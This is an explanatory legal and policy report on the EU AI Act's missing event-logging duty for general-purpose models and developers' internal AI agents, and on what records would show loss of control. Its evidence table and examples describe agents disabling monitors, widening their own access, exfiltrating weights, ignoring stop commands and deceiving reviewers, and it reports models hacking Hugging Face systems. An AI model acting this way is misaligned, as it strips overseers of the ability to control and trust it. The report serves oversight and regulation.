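# The missing record-keeping duty for general-purpose AI models and developers' internal AI use

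## What is a record-keeping duty, and what would be evidence of loss of control?

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. High-risk systems are those meant for listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or keeping a power grid safe. This record-keeping duty does not cover general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. It also does not cover a developer's use of such models inside its own company, unless that use is itself high-risk. Yet developers may use their most capable models internally for months before anyone else can use them. If people began to lose control of a model during that time, the duty would not guarantee that any record of it existed.

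### The parts of the Act that matter here

The Act treats systems and models separately. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many such systems. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and a chatbot that runs on GPT-4 is a system. An agent is also a system, one that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a code editor or a browser.

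The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, or puts the system into service. The deployer uses a system under its own authority. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act give the example of a CV-screening tool. The company that develops the tool is the provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer.

A system counts as high-risk because of its intended purpose. It qualifies if it is a product covered by existing EU product law, such as medical software, or a safety component of such a product. It also qualifies if its provider intends it for a use listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that rewrites a company's own software is therefore usually not high-risk, even if it is far more capable than a job-applicant ranking program that is.

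The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do take capability into account. The Act classes the most capable as models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) belongs in this class. A provider can ask the European Commission to set the presumption aside, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. One risk the Commission mentions is that a powerful model could "escape human control". The Act thus addresses loss of control, but it does so through assessment and reporting.

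The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these providers. It also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Its enforcement powers over model providers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

### Four kinds of record

Companies that build AI produce a lot of paperwork about it. The kind of records they keep determines whether any of it would explain what happened if something went wrong.

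An event log is a record that a system makes automatically, as it runs, of what it received, produced or did, and when. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, *Article 12* requires the log to include, among other things, the start and end time of each use. The fullest log of an agent's work is a transcript, which holds all the inputs, outputs and tool calls from one run and, if the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

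Technical documentation is a written description of how a developer built, tested and safeguarded a model or system. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes a passage from it in which the company explains that it deployed several snapshots of the model for provisional internal use during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". The passage shows that internal use took place and grew, but it does not describe what any copy of the model did on any occasion.

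An incident report is an account written after something has gone wrong. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September 2026 and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*.

A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely it is. For example, companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to writing scenarios in which a systemic risk might materialise. Providers can use this voluntary code, dated July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. A scenario might describe a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of secure storage.

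Suppose that a monitoring program on a developer's computers stopped for two hours in March, and that in June somebody asks whether an agent switched it off. The technical documentation would describe the monitor and perhaps its performance in tests. The risk assessment would give only an earlier estimate of how likely such an act was. An incident report would exist only if somebody had noticed the gap, and its author would have needed another source for the facts. Of these records, only the event log can settle what the agent did, because it could contain the command, the time, the account that issued it and the permission under which it ran.

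However, a log that held only start and end times would show only that the agent was running on the Tuesday, and one that the agent could edit would be of very little use as evidence.

### What loss of control would look like in the records

Appendix 1.4 of the Code of Practice defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources of these risks include a mismatch between the model's behaviour and what people intend or value, deception, power-seeking, and resistance to having its goals changed. The risks may also come from a model's ability to reason about itself, to copy or improve itself, and to build or improve other AI models on its own.

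The definition of loss of control depends on what people are able to do, and it does not require damage. A model that kept running despite every instruction to stop would meet the definition even if its work was harmless. Evidence therefore has to show what the model did, what people tried to do to it, and whether they succeeded. A log of the model's outputs alone would miss people's attempts and their results.

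The appendices also list sources of risk, including a model's capability to evade human oversight, its capability to modify the environment in which it runs, its access to tools, and the level of human oversight. The glossary defines "(self-)exfiltration" of weights as access to them or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. Under the Code of Practice, model evaluation teams should have access, as appropriate, to a model's chains of thought, which are the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The entries below illustrate the kinds of evidence one can infer from these passages.

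| Type of evidence | An entry that would raise concern | An innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | An agent starts further copies of itself that its task did not need | A loosely worded instruction |
| Changes to permissions or monitoring | An agent widens its own account's access or stops a monitor | An engineer asked for the change |
| Written reasoning | The model plans to hide a step from its reviewers | The run was a test that invited such a plan |
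| Access to model weights | Weight files leave secure storage under an agent's account | A scheduled backup |
| Human approvals and interventions | An agent goes on acting after a person tells it to stop | The stop command arrived late |

The last column matters as much as the middle one because hardly any of these entries proves anything alone. To tell whether a monitor was stopped for routine maintenance, an investigator has to connect the command with the instruction that preceded it and with the person, if any, who approved it. A model's written reasoning helps show intent but needs to be read with caution, since it may not match what drives the model's behaviour.

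The word "reliably" in the definition also makes loss of control harder to establish, because one incident may not be enough. One ignored stop command may be a network fault, but thirty in a month, all during the same sort of task, are harder to explain that way. Telling these cases apart requires records of normal operation as well as incidents, which is a reason not to log only when something looks suspicious.

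Deception strengthens that argument. If a model deceived its overseers well, nobody would have a reason to open an investigation or write a report, so any record that begins when a person notices a problem would be missing. Only a record that the surrounding software makes automatically for every run could reveal the deception later.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model or system inside the company, either before releasing it or without ever doing so. Pistillo treats it as an umbrella term. The company may be the only user temporarily or for the model's whole life, and it may use the model for legal, human resources or research work. The level of autonomy can also vary, from doing small, self-contained tasks to possibly running large parts of the company's work in the future.

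GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. More recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also appear to have been used internally before release. It is disputed whether the Act applies during such a period. Pistillo calls this an open question, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that are never released to the public.

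Researchers worry most about the use of AI in AI research and development, where a company has its best models design, train or improve their successors. Pistillo summarises the concern as being that capabilities could grow so fast that people cannot understand, audit or control the result. Greater autonomy also tends to mean less human oversight, because every human check slows the work.

Anthropic published figures on its internal AI use in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic also said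 that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured. These are one company's self-reported figures, and the agent count covers only one platform, but they are enough to show that a few engineers could not watch the work as it happens.

Records matter more for a developer's internal AI use than for a product on the market. When a bank buys a CV-screening tool, the developer and the bank both know something about how it behaves, and rejected applicants may complain. When a developer uses its own model internally, there may be no customer. The same company builds the model, gives it work, monitors it and stores whatever records exist. Its AI agents may also have access to the code and computers that the monitoring depends on. Harm can also reach outside the developer. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI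 paused some training after finding that its models had hacked external systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Made, kept and seen

To yield usable evidence of loss of control, a law, a code or a company policy must pass three tests: the company makes a record, the company keeps it, and someone outside the company can see it.

The first test is whether records exist and how detailed they are. Anthropic appears to do well on it, at least on its main platform. An automated monitor checks all of the agents' actions before they take effect. According to Mint, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which go to a person. So it is technically possible to record and screen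 agents' work at this scale. But Anthropic does this voluntarily, which doesn't guarantee that other developers do it or that Anthropic will still do it next year.

A record that passes the first test can still fail the second. A company may delete transcripts after a few weeks to save storage or protect privacy, or keep only the flagged ones. The recitals of the Code of Practice, its introductory statements of principle, acknowledge that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of a serious incident. Keeping a record also means keeping it intact, because if an agent under investigation could have altered the file, an investigator has to check whether it did.

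The result of the third test depends largely on who the outsider is. A regulator may have legal power to demand documents, but it cannot obtain a log that the company never made or has already deleted, and it has to know enough to ask for the documents. Evaluators whom the company invites may see more, on terms the company sets. The public sees what the company publishes. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI systems are speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its own employees'.

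An earlier review illustrates how far invited access goes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic's invitation and concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed staff and were free to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic then redacted much of the published report, for commercial reasons and to avoid giving rivals a roadmap. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

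## What must high-risk AI systems log, and why are general-purpose models left out?

*Article 12* sets out what a high-risk AI system must be able to record, and Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act specify who keeps the logs and for how long. The EU postponed all three provisions in 2026, so no company has to comply with them yet. They still show which logging duties the Act sets for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

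### What the system must be able to record

Under Article 12(1), high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The provider must build in this ability before it sells the system or puts it into service. The paragraph does not define an event or set a format or level of detail. A recruitment tool might comply by recording one line per applicant or by storing every step of its scoring.

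Article 12(2) requires the log to capture events that help identify when the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification". The log must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original law, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

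Suppose a recruitment tool starts rejecting nearly every applicant with a foreign degree after an update. To discover this and trace the cause, the provider needs each score, its date and the software version that produced it. Article 12(2) does not list those entries, but it gives a regulator good grounds to expect them. It also does not mention loss of control. An agent that switched off its own monitor would arguably create a safety risk, so a high-risk agent's log should probably record the act, but a provider could reasonably disagree.

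Only Article 12(3) prescribes what logs must contain, and it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. These logs must record the times of each use, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator would want that kind of identity record for any powerful agent. For every other high-risk system, the Act lets the provider decide whether the log names anyone.

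### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If a bank runs a CV-screening tool on its own servers, the bank must keep the logs. If the tool runs on its developer's cloud, the duty falls mainly on the developer. A company that develops a high-risk system and uses it internally is both provider and deployer, so nobody else has a copy to check its logs against.

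Under both articles, logs must be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, overrides that minimum. Article 21 also requires providers to give a competent authority access to the logs on a reasoned request. On paper, then, the rules for high-risk systems require logs to be created, kept and made available for outside inspection.

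Providers must keep documentation much longer than logs. Article 18 requires them to keep the technical documentation, the quality management system documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If a high-risk system malfunctions in January 2028 and an authority opens a case in January 2029, the authority can still obtain the description of how the provider built and tested the system. But the provider may have lawfully deleted the logs from the day of the malfunction, if six months was an appropriate retention period for that kind of system.

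### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

The EU delayed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on 24 July 2026 that entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk rules, including *Article 12*, now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as AI in medical devices.

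According to recital 40 of the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU postponed the date because standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. Recital 39 clarifies that a provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. This grace period probably matters less for AI agents, which developers update often, than for machinery.

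The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 12. Its recitals on supervision, testing and timing (24 to 41) mention no change to the log-keeping rules in Articles 19 and 26, so the six-month minimum appears to stand. Under the amended Article 75, on supervision, the AI Office has exclusive competence over most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and over deployers within that group. A large developer that used its own model internally for a high-risk purpose would therefore usually answer to the AI Office rather than a national authority.

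Much of what Article 12 will mean in practice depends on technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a European standard, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirement it covers, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. The two drafts that deal with logging are the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. The latter is part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and comes from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

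Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither standard was finished. The international draft had reached its final-draft stage, and the European one was at its enquiry stage, when CEN's members comment on it. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European adoption of the international standard, less than six months before the first deadline. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging in AI systems generally. A developer could therefore choose to apply it to its internal coding agents, whether or not they are high-risk.

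### What model providers must produce instead

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent to Article 12. Article 53 applies to providers of all such models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain. These provisions would give an investigator little help in finding out what an agent did at a particular time.

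| Provision | What the provider must produce or do | What it reveals about one run of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a); Annex XI, section 1 | Documentation of the model's tasks, architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use | Nothing directly; it describes the model |
| Annex XI, section 2 (systemic risk only) | Evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, fine-tuning and, where applicable, system architecture | How the model behaved in tests |
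| Article 53(1)(b) | Information for companies that build systems on the model | The model's general capabilities and limits |
| Article 53(1)(c) and (d) | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Nothing |
| Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Model evaluations, and assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Test results and estimates |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Tracking, documentation and reporting of serious incidents | An account written afterwards, if somebody noticed |
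| Article 55(1)(d) | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Nothing directly |

Two entries, evaluations and cybersecurity, come close to an event log. Evaluations usually generate transcripts, because a tester has to see what the model did to score it, but Annex XI requires the results, and a table of scores can be enough without the transcripts. A company that guards its model weights well will normally log who opens the files, and that log could show an agent copying them. However, Article 55 requires the protection without specifying the log, and a record of access to the weights would not show what the agent did elsewhere.

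### One model in two systems

Whether a system needs an event log depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Two systems built on the same model can therefore differ in whether they must keep a log.

A company might license a general-purpose model and build a recruitment tool on it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, which the researchers worked through with a bank. The software extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it to numbers, scores each applicant against the job and draws up a shortlist. Human recruiters make the final decision. Annex III lists the recruitment and selection of people, so the tool is high-risk and Article 12 will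 require it to keep logs.

The logging duty falls on the company that built the tool. Punzi and colleagues explain that the model's developer has only the duties of a model provider, unless it also provides the high-risk system, in which case it has both sets of duties. This division can leave gaps, because the tool's provider can record the CV it sends to the model and the score it gets back, but depends on the developer for information about the model itself.

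The same model can also run as a coding agent, with a code editor, a command line and an account on the company's servers. The agent can change thousands of files and delete a database, and it may work for hours before anyone checks the result. Its provider intends it for software development, which Annex III does not mention, so the logging duty in Article 12 does not apply to it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm this reading. The draft, published in May 2026, is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version at the end of 2026. Under the part on Annex III, only the intended purpose decides whether a system falls within a listed use, so human involvement makes no difference at that step. A provider cannot take a recruitment tool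 out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. By the same logic, a coding agent does not become high-risk because its developer stops having a person review its work.

The European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk under the Act. Designation brings the duties in the table above, which do not include event logging. A developer whose model becomes more autonomous may therefore have to do more evaluation and reporting without having to record what its agents do.

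If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. This could bring many general assistants within the logging duty because somebody might use them to judge job applicants. A provider can avoid the duty by clearly limiting the system's purpose in all its materials. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertisements show the product ranking candidates.

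### Internal uses that could be high-risk

The European Commission has no separate rules for AI agents. In its answers, it applies the existing rules for models and systems to them, including the high-risk rules if an agent's purpose makes it high-risk. It describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible topic for their future work.

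If the Act covers a developer's use of its own models, which is disputed, high-risk uses would most likely arise in human resources. A developer that used its own model to rank job applicants would need logs, just as a bank would. Annex III also covers systems for decisions on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may qualify as high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final choice.

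An agent that assigns software bugs to engineers would probably fall into this category if it chose them by past performance, but probably not if it passed each bug to whichever engineer was free. Workers in Annex III are people, so an agent that assigns work only to other AI agents does not come closer to the high-risk class, however many it directs.

A company cannot avoid the record-keeping duty by splitting the work among several agents. Suppose one agent collects data on engineers' output, a second ranks the engineers and a third drafts recommendations for dismissal. The European Commission would assess linked agents as a single system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. A provider may still claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that improves work a person has already completed. The exemption does not apply if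 the system profiles people, and an agent that ranked engineers by their individual records would very likely be profiling them.

A tool's purpose can also change after the company introduces it. Staff may first use an internal assistant for code and later ask it to draft performance reviews. Data Protection Report warns that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by using a general-purpose tool, including an internal one, for a high-risk purpose. A developer in this position would need logs for the performance reviews. It could perhaps log the whole assistant, but it could also set up a separate, logged tool for human resources and leave the coding agents as they were.

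Critical digital infrastructure looks like a more promising route to logging, since large developers depend on data centres and cloud services, and some run their own. Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating such infrastructure. The Act's general definition of a safety component includes parts that fulfil a safety function and parts whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55 gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

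An agent that controlled the fire alarms or emergency cooling in a data centre could therefore be high-risk, but one that allocated computing jobs among processors to save time or electricity probably would not be. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the draft guidelines distinguish safety functions from optimisation and quality control. Recital 55 also excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. This exclusion covers agents whose logs would be among the most useful, such as one that has wide access to the company's network so that it can find and repair weaknesses.

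Annex III does not list AI research. If an agent designs experiments, writes training code or helps to build the next model, its purpose is not on the list, however much of the work it does. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. But Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight areas that Annex III already names, and AI development is not one of them. The EU's legislators would have to change the Act to cover such work, unless the Commission could fit it under the existing area of critical infrastructure.

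### The reasons for leaving models out

A model is a file of numbers, and there are events to log only when software loads the file, feeds it an input and acts on the output. Under Recital 97, models are components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download cannot see how others use them. It therefore could not meet a duty to log every use, and it makes sense to place the duty on whoever provides or operates the system.

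This argument is weaker when a developer runs its own models. When a developer hosts a commercial model, every request passes through computers that the developer or its cloud supplier operates. In internal deployment, the developer also runs the agent and its tools, so it can record every command when the software executes it. Anthropic's automated monitor of its internal agents depends on such data. The technical objection is a reason to apply a logging duty to running systems, but not a reason to exempt an agent because its purpose is to write software.

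Proportionality is a stronger consideration. The Act is meant to burden only a small part of the market. According to the Commission's answers, it estimated when preparing the proposal that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. In the draft guidelines, the Commission defends the closed list in Annex III by arguing that it spares most systems unnecessary burdens. A duty to log every use of every general-purpose system would reach small firms that use a chatbot to write invoices, and it would produce a lot of data that no one would read.

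That reasoning suits the harms Annex III mainly addresses, which depend on what people use a system for. A biased score, for example, does much more harm in employment decisions than in sorting holiday photographs. Loss of control depends much more on what the model can do, which permissions it has and how closely people supervise it, so a list of purposes is a poor way to decide which systems' activity should be logged. A duty that covered only internal agents at the developers of the most capable models would also apply to very few companies, all with large engineering staffs.

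Privacy is another reason to limit logging requirements. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a compulsory log of every conversation would create a store of intimate data that hackers could steal and police could demand. Articles 19 and 26(6) account for this by letting data protection law override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Internal coding agents raise fewer privacy concerns because they mostly handle source code and experiments, but a full transcript also shows what each employee asked for, when, and how often the work failed. If the company used an AI system to evaluate its engineers from those transcripts, that system could itself be high-risk under Annex III.

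### When a compliant log proves little

Extending Article 12 to internal agents might not be enough. In a July technical report, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argued that a company can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still lack the records an authority needs to answer the questions before it. The report deals with yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left the company, whether a human was able to intervene, and whether an agent had valid authority when it acted.

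Janssen states the criterion formally. Let D be the question and E the record. The record is sufficient to answer the question only if there is some procedure f such that f(E) gives the true answer to D in every case within its scope. Suppose a log shows that an agent deleted a file at 14:02 and that its permissions allowed it. The log would be the same whether an engineer was watching and could have stopped the deletion, or her access had lapsed the week before. A procedure that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer in both cases about whether she could have stopped it, and will be wrong in one of them.

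To avoid this, the record must also classify events in the law's terms, for example by marking a file as protected data or a destination as external. And it must show the relation that the answer depends on: which information came from which source, who held authority at that moment, or how long a person had to step in. Janssen's main example has two agents in one firm. The first may read confidential papers about a deal, and the second may send messages to the trading desk. Both actions are permitted and logged, but the log cannot show whether anything from the papers reached the traders unless it traces where the message's content came from.

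He does not claim that Article 12 requires such records. He finds a firmer basis in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. A company can hardly prove effective oversight with a log that doesn't show whether anyone could have intervened. Article 12(2) may also support his case more than he claims. It covers events relevant to identifying risks, and a standards body or regulator could reasonably read this to include changes in who could stop the system.

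The argument's logic is hard to fault, but its practical importance depends on how little real logs record. Janssen assumes a log that contains little more than the action, the time and whether the system permitted it. A full transcript of a coding agent also contains the instruction, the files it read and its messages to other agents, from which an investigator can often reconstruct the missing relation. He accepts that his criterion would be trivial if companies' records already contained this information. He plans to test it by giving the same cases to three panels of experts, one with plain action logs, one with logs that also trace the origin of information, and one with fully classified records. The July version reports no results.

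The question about human intervention matters most for loss of control, because the Code of Practice defines loss of control by what people can reliably do. A transcript is a good record of what the agent did, but it usually will not show which engineers were authorized to stop the agent, whether their access worked at the time, or how long they had before the action became irreversible. That information is in other systems, such as the company's access controls and staff rotas, and an investigator can combine it with the transcript only if the company has kept both for the same period. Janssen also notes that even a richer record covers only the points where the company has installed logging, and misses what happens inside the model.

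## Does the AI Act apply to a developer's own use of its models?

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies when a developer uses its own model only inside the company. The Act does not mention internal deployment, whereas California's law on large frontier developers explicitly covers it. Lawyers therefore have to work from general terms that the EU took from its product-safety law, which mostly deals with goods that a company supplies to others.

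Pistillo weighs the arguments on both sides in the May 2026 version of his commentary and concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal deployment, with a narrow exception for purely scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of his analysis, reaches the same conclusion and calls the question open.

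### The terms that decide the question

Under Article 2(1)(a), the EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market, or that put AI systems into service in the Union. Article 3 defines these terms.

| Term | Covers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market, Article 3(9) | Systems and models | Making the system or model available on the Union market for the first time |
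| Making available on the market, Article 3(10) | Systems and models | Supplying it for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, paid or free |
| Putting into service, Article 3(11) | Systems only | Supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use in the Union |

Only the definition of "putting into service" mentions own use, and it covers systems, not models. An internal agent therefore comes under the Act more easily than the model inside it. This matters because the duties in Articles 53 and 55 fall on providers of models, and the Act imposes few duties in relation to a coding agent that is not a high-risk system.

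### The case for coverage

Suppose a developer builds an agent for the engineers in its Paris office and gives it to them. On Pistillo's reading, the developer has put an AI system into service, because it has supplied the system for its own use in the Union. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are customers or employees. The intended-purpose condition is also met, because the provider sets that purpose, which here is to help the company's engineers.

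Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union, wherever the provider developed the system. Pistillo suggests that staff in the Union could count as deployers even if their employer is American. The company seems more likely to be the deployer, since an individual engineer does not use the agent under her own authority, but the Act would apply to the system in either case.

Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act applies to companies outside the EU if people in the Union use their AI system's output. Pistillo gives the example of a non-EU developer that runs an agent abroad to speed up its AI research and shares the results with its European staff, who use them.

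All of this concerns systems. To argue that the Act also covers the model, Pistillo relies mainly on Recital 97. Under that recital, if a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models then apply alongside those for systems. Most internal deployment would meet these conditions, because a model can do little work until the developer has built it into a system with tools and permissions.

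Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which "placing on the market" includes use in the provider's own business. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation expressly includes use in a trader's own business. But he admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. It also departs from ordinary usage, since few people would say a company had marketed a tool by giving it to its own staff.

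### "Purely internal processes"

Recital 97 also limits the argument based on it. The obligations for models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties, and the use does not affect people's rights. A model used only to summarise the developer's own meetings would probably be exempt.

This exemption usually does not cover a frontier developer's best models, because their training exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), therefore treats the absence of systemic risk as a separate condition for the exemption.

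The sentence containing "always" takes an exemption away from models that the Act otherwise covers. The developer must still have placed the model on the Union market, or put a system containing it into service there. Reading "always" to bring every model with systemic risk under the Act, whether or not anyone has released it, probably goes too far.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give examples of placing a model on the market. One is a developer's internal use of a model, if that use is "essential" to something the company offers to others or affects people's rights in the Union. The example covers only these two kinds of internal use, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats both conditions. Pistillo quotes only the part about use for "internal processes", which makes the example look like support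 for covering internal use in general.

The guidelines' example does not mention systemic risk. If a developer uses a model with systemic risk for internal work that is not essential and affects nobody's rights, the 2024 answers suggest that the Act applies, but the example does not. Neither source settles the question, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

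Much would then depend on what "essential" means, which the guidelines do not explain. A model that screens every request to a public chatbot is clearly essential to that service. It is less clear whether agents that write the chatbot's code are essential, because the company could in principle hire people to do the same work. That would be harder to argue for a developer whose agents lead a quarter of its research and development, as Anthropic says Claude does.

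### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is based on the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which mentions "putting into service" for AI systems but not for models, so a developer that only uses its model internally has not done anything with the model that would bring it under the provision. Pistillo replies with Recital 97, but a recital carries less weight than an article. Under the case law he cites, a recital can clarify a rule but cannot depart from it, and he relies on this principle himself to reject a broad research exemption in Recital 109.

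A court would therefore have to accept that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means and does not add a new way of doing it. Article 3(11) gives this reading a little support, since its wording implies that a company can supply a system to itself. A developer would answer that the words "own use" appear there but not in the definitions that apply to models.

Pistillo also notes that leaving these models out could have an odd result, with the Act covering internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but exempting those built on the most powerful ones. He acknowledges that this might be consistent with the lighter duties the EU generally gave to model providers.

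A more serious difficulty is that Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market. If a developer uses an unreleased model only to design and train its successor, that is research and development in the ordinary sense, so the exclusion would cover the use that worries researchers most.

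Pistillo answers that the exclusion ends once staff receive an agent built on the model, because the model then counts as placed on the market under Recital 97. The recital also limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a model that also drafts contracts would lose it. One could also argue that the legislators probably had in mind work on the model itself, such as testing a prototype, and not work that the model does on something else. But the text does not draw that distinction, and a developer's lawyers would argue that the exclusion covers both.

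Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models from the Act if their developer made them and put them into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a company also uses for legal work or sells to customers has other purposes. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, for which the exemption lasts only until the system enters service or reaches the market.

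Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. In AI, the equivalent of scientific research might be deliberately training a model to misbehave in order to study the fault. Finding ways to use processors more efficiently when training the next commercial model would be product-oriented.

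The analogy has limits, as Pistillo recognises. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include applied and privately funded work. A discovery about how models learn may end up in a product a year later. Because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, a developer could also build a research agent on its general-purpose model and claim that the agent exists only for science, even if the model does not. That claim would be weak if the agent was used to improve the company's next product.

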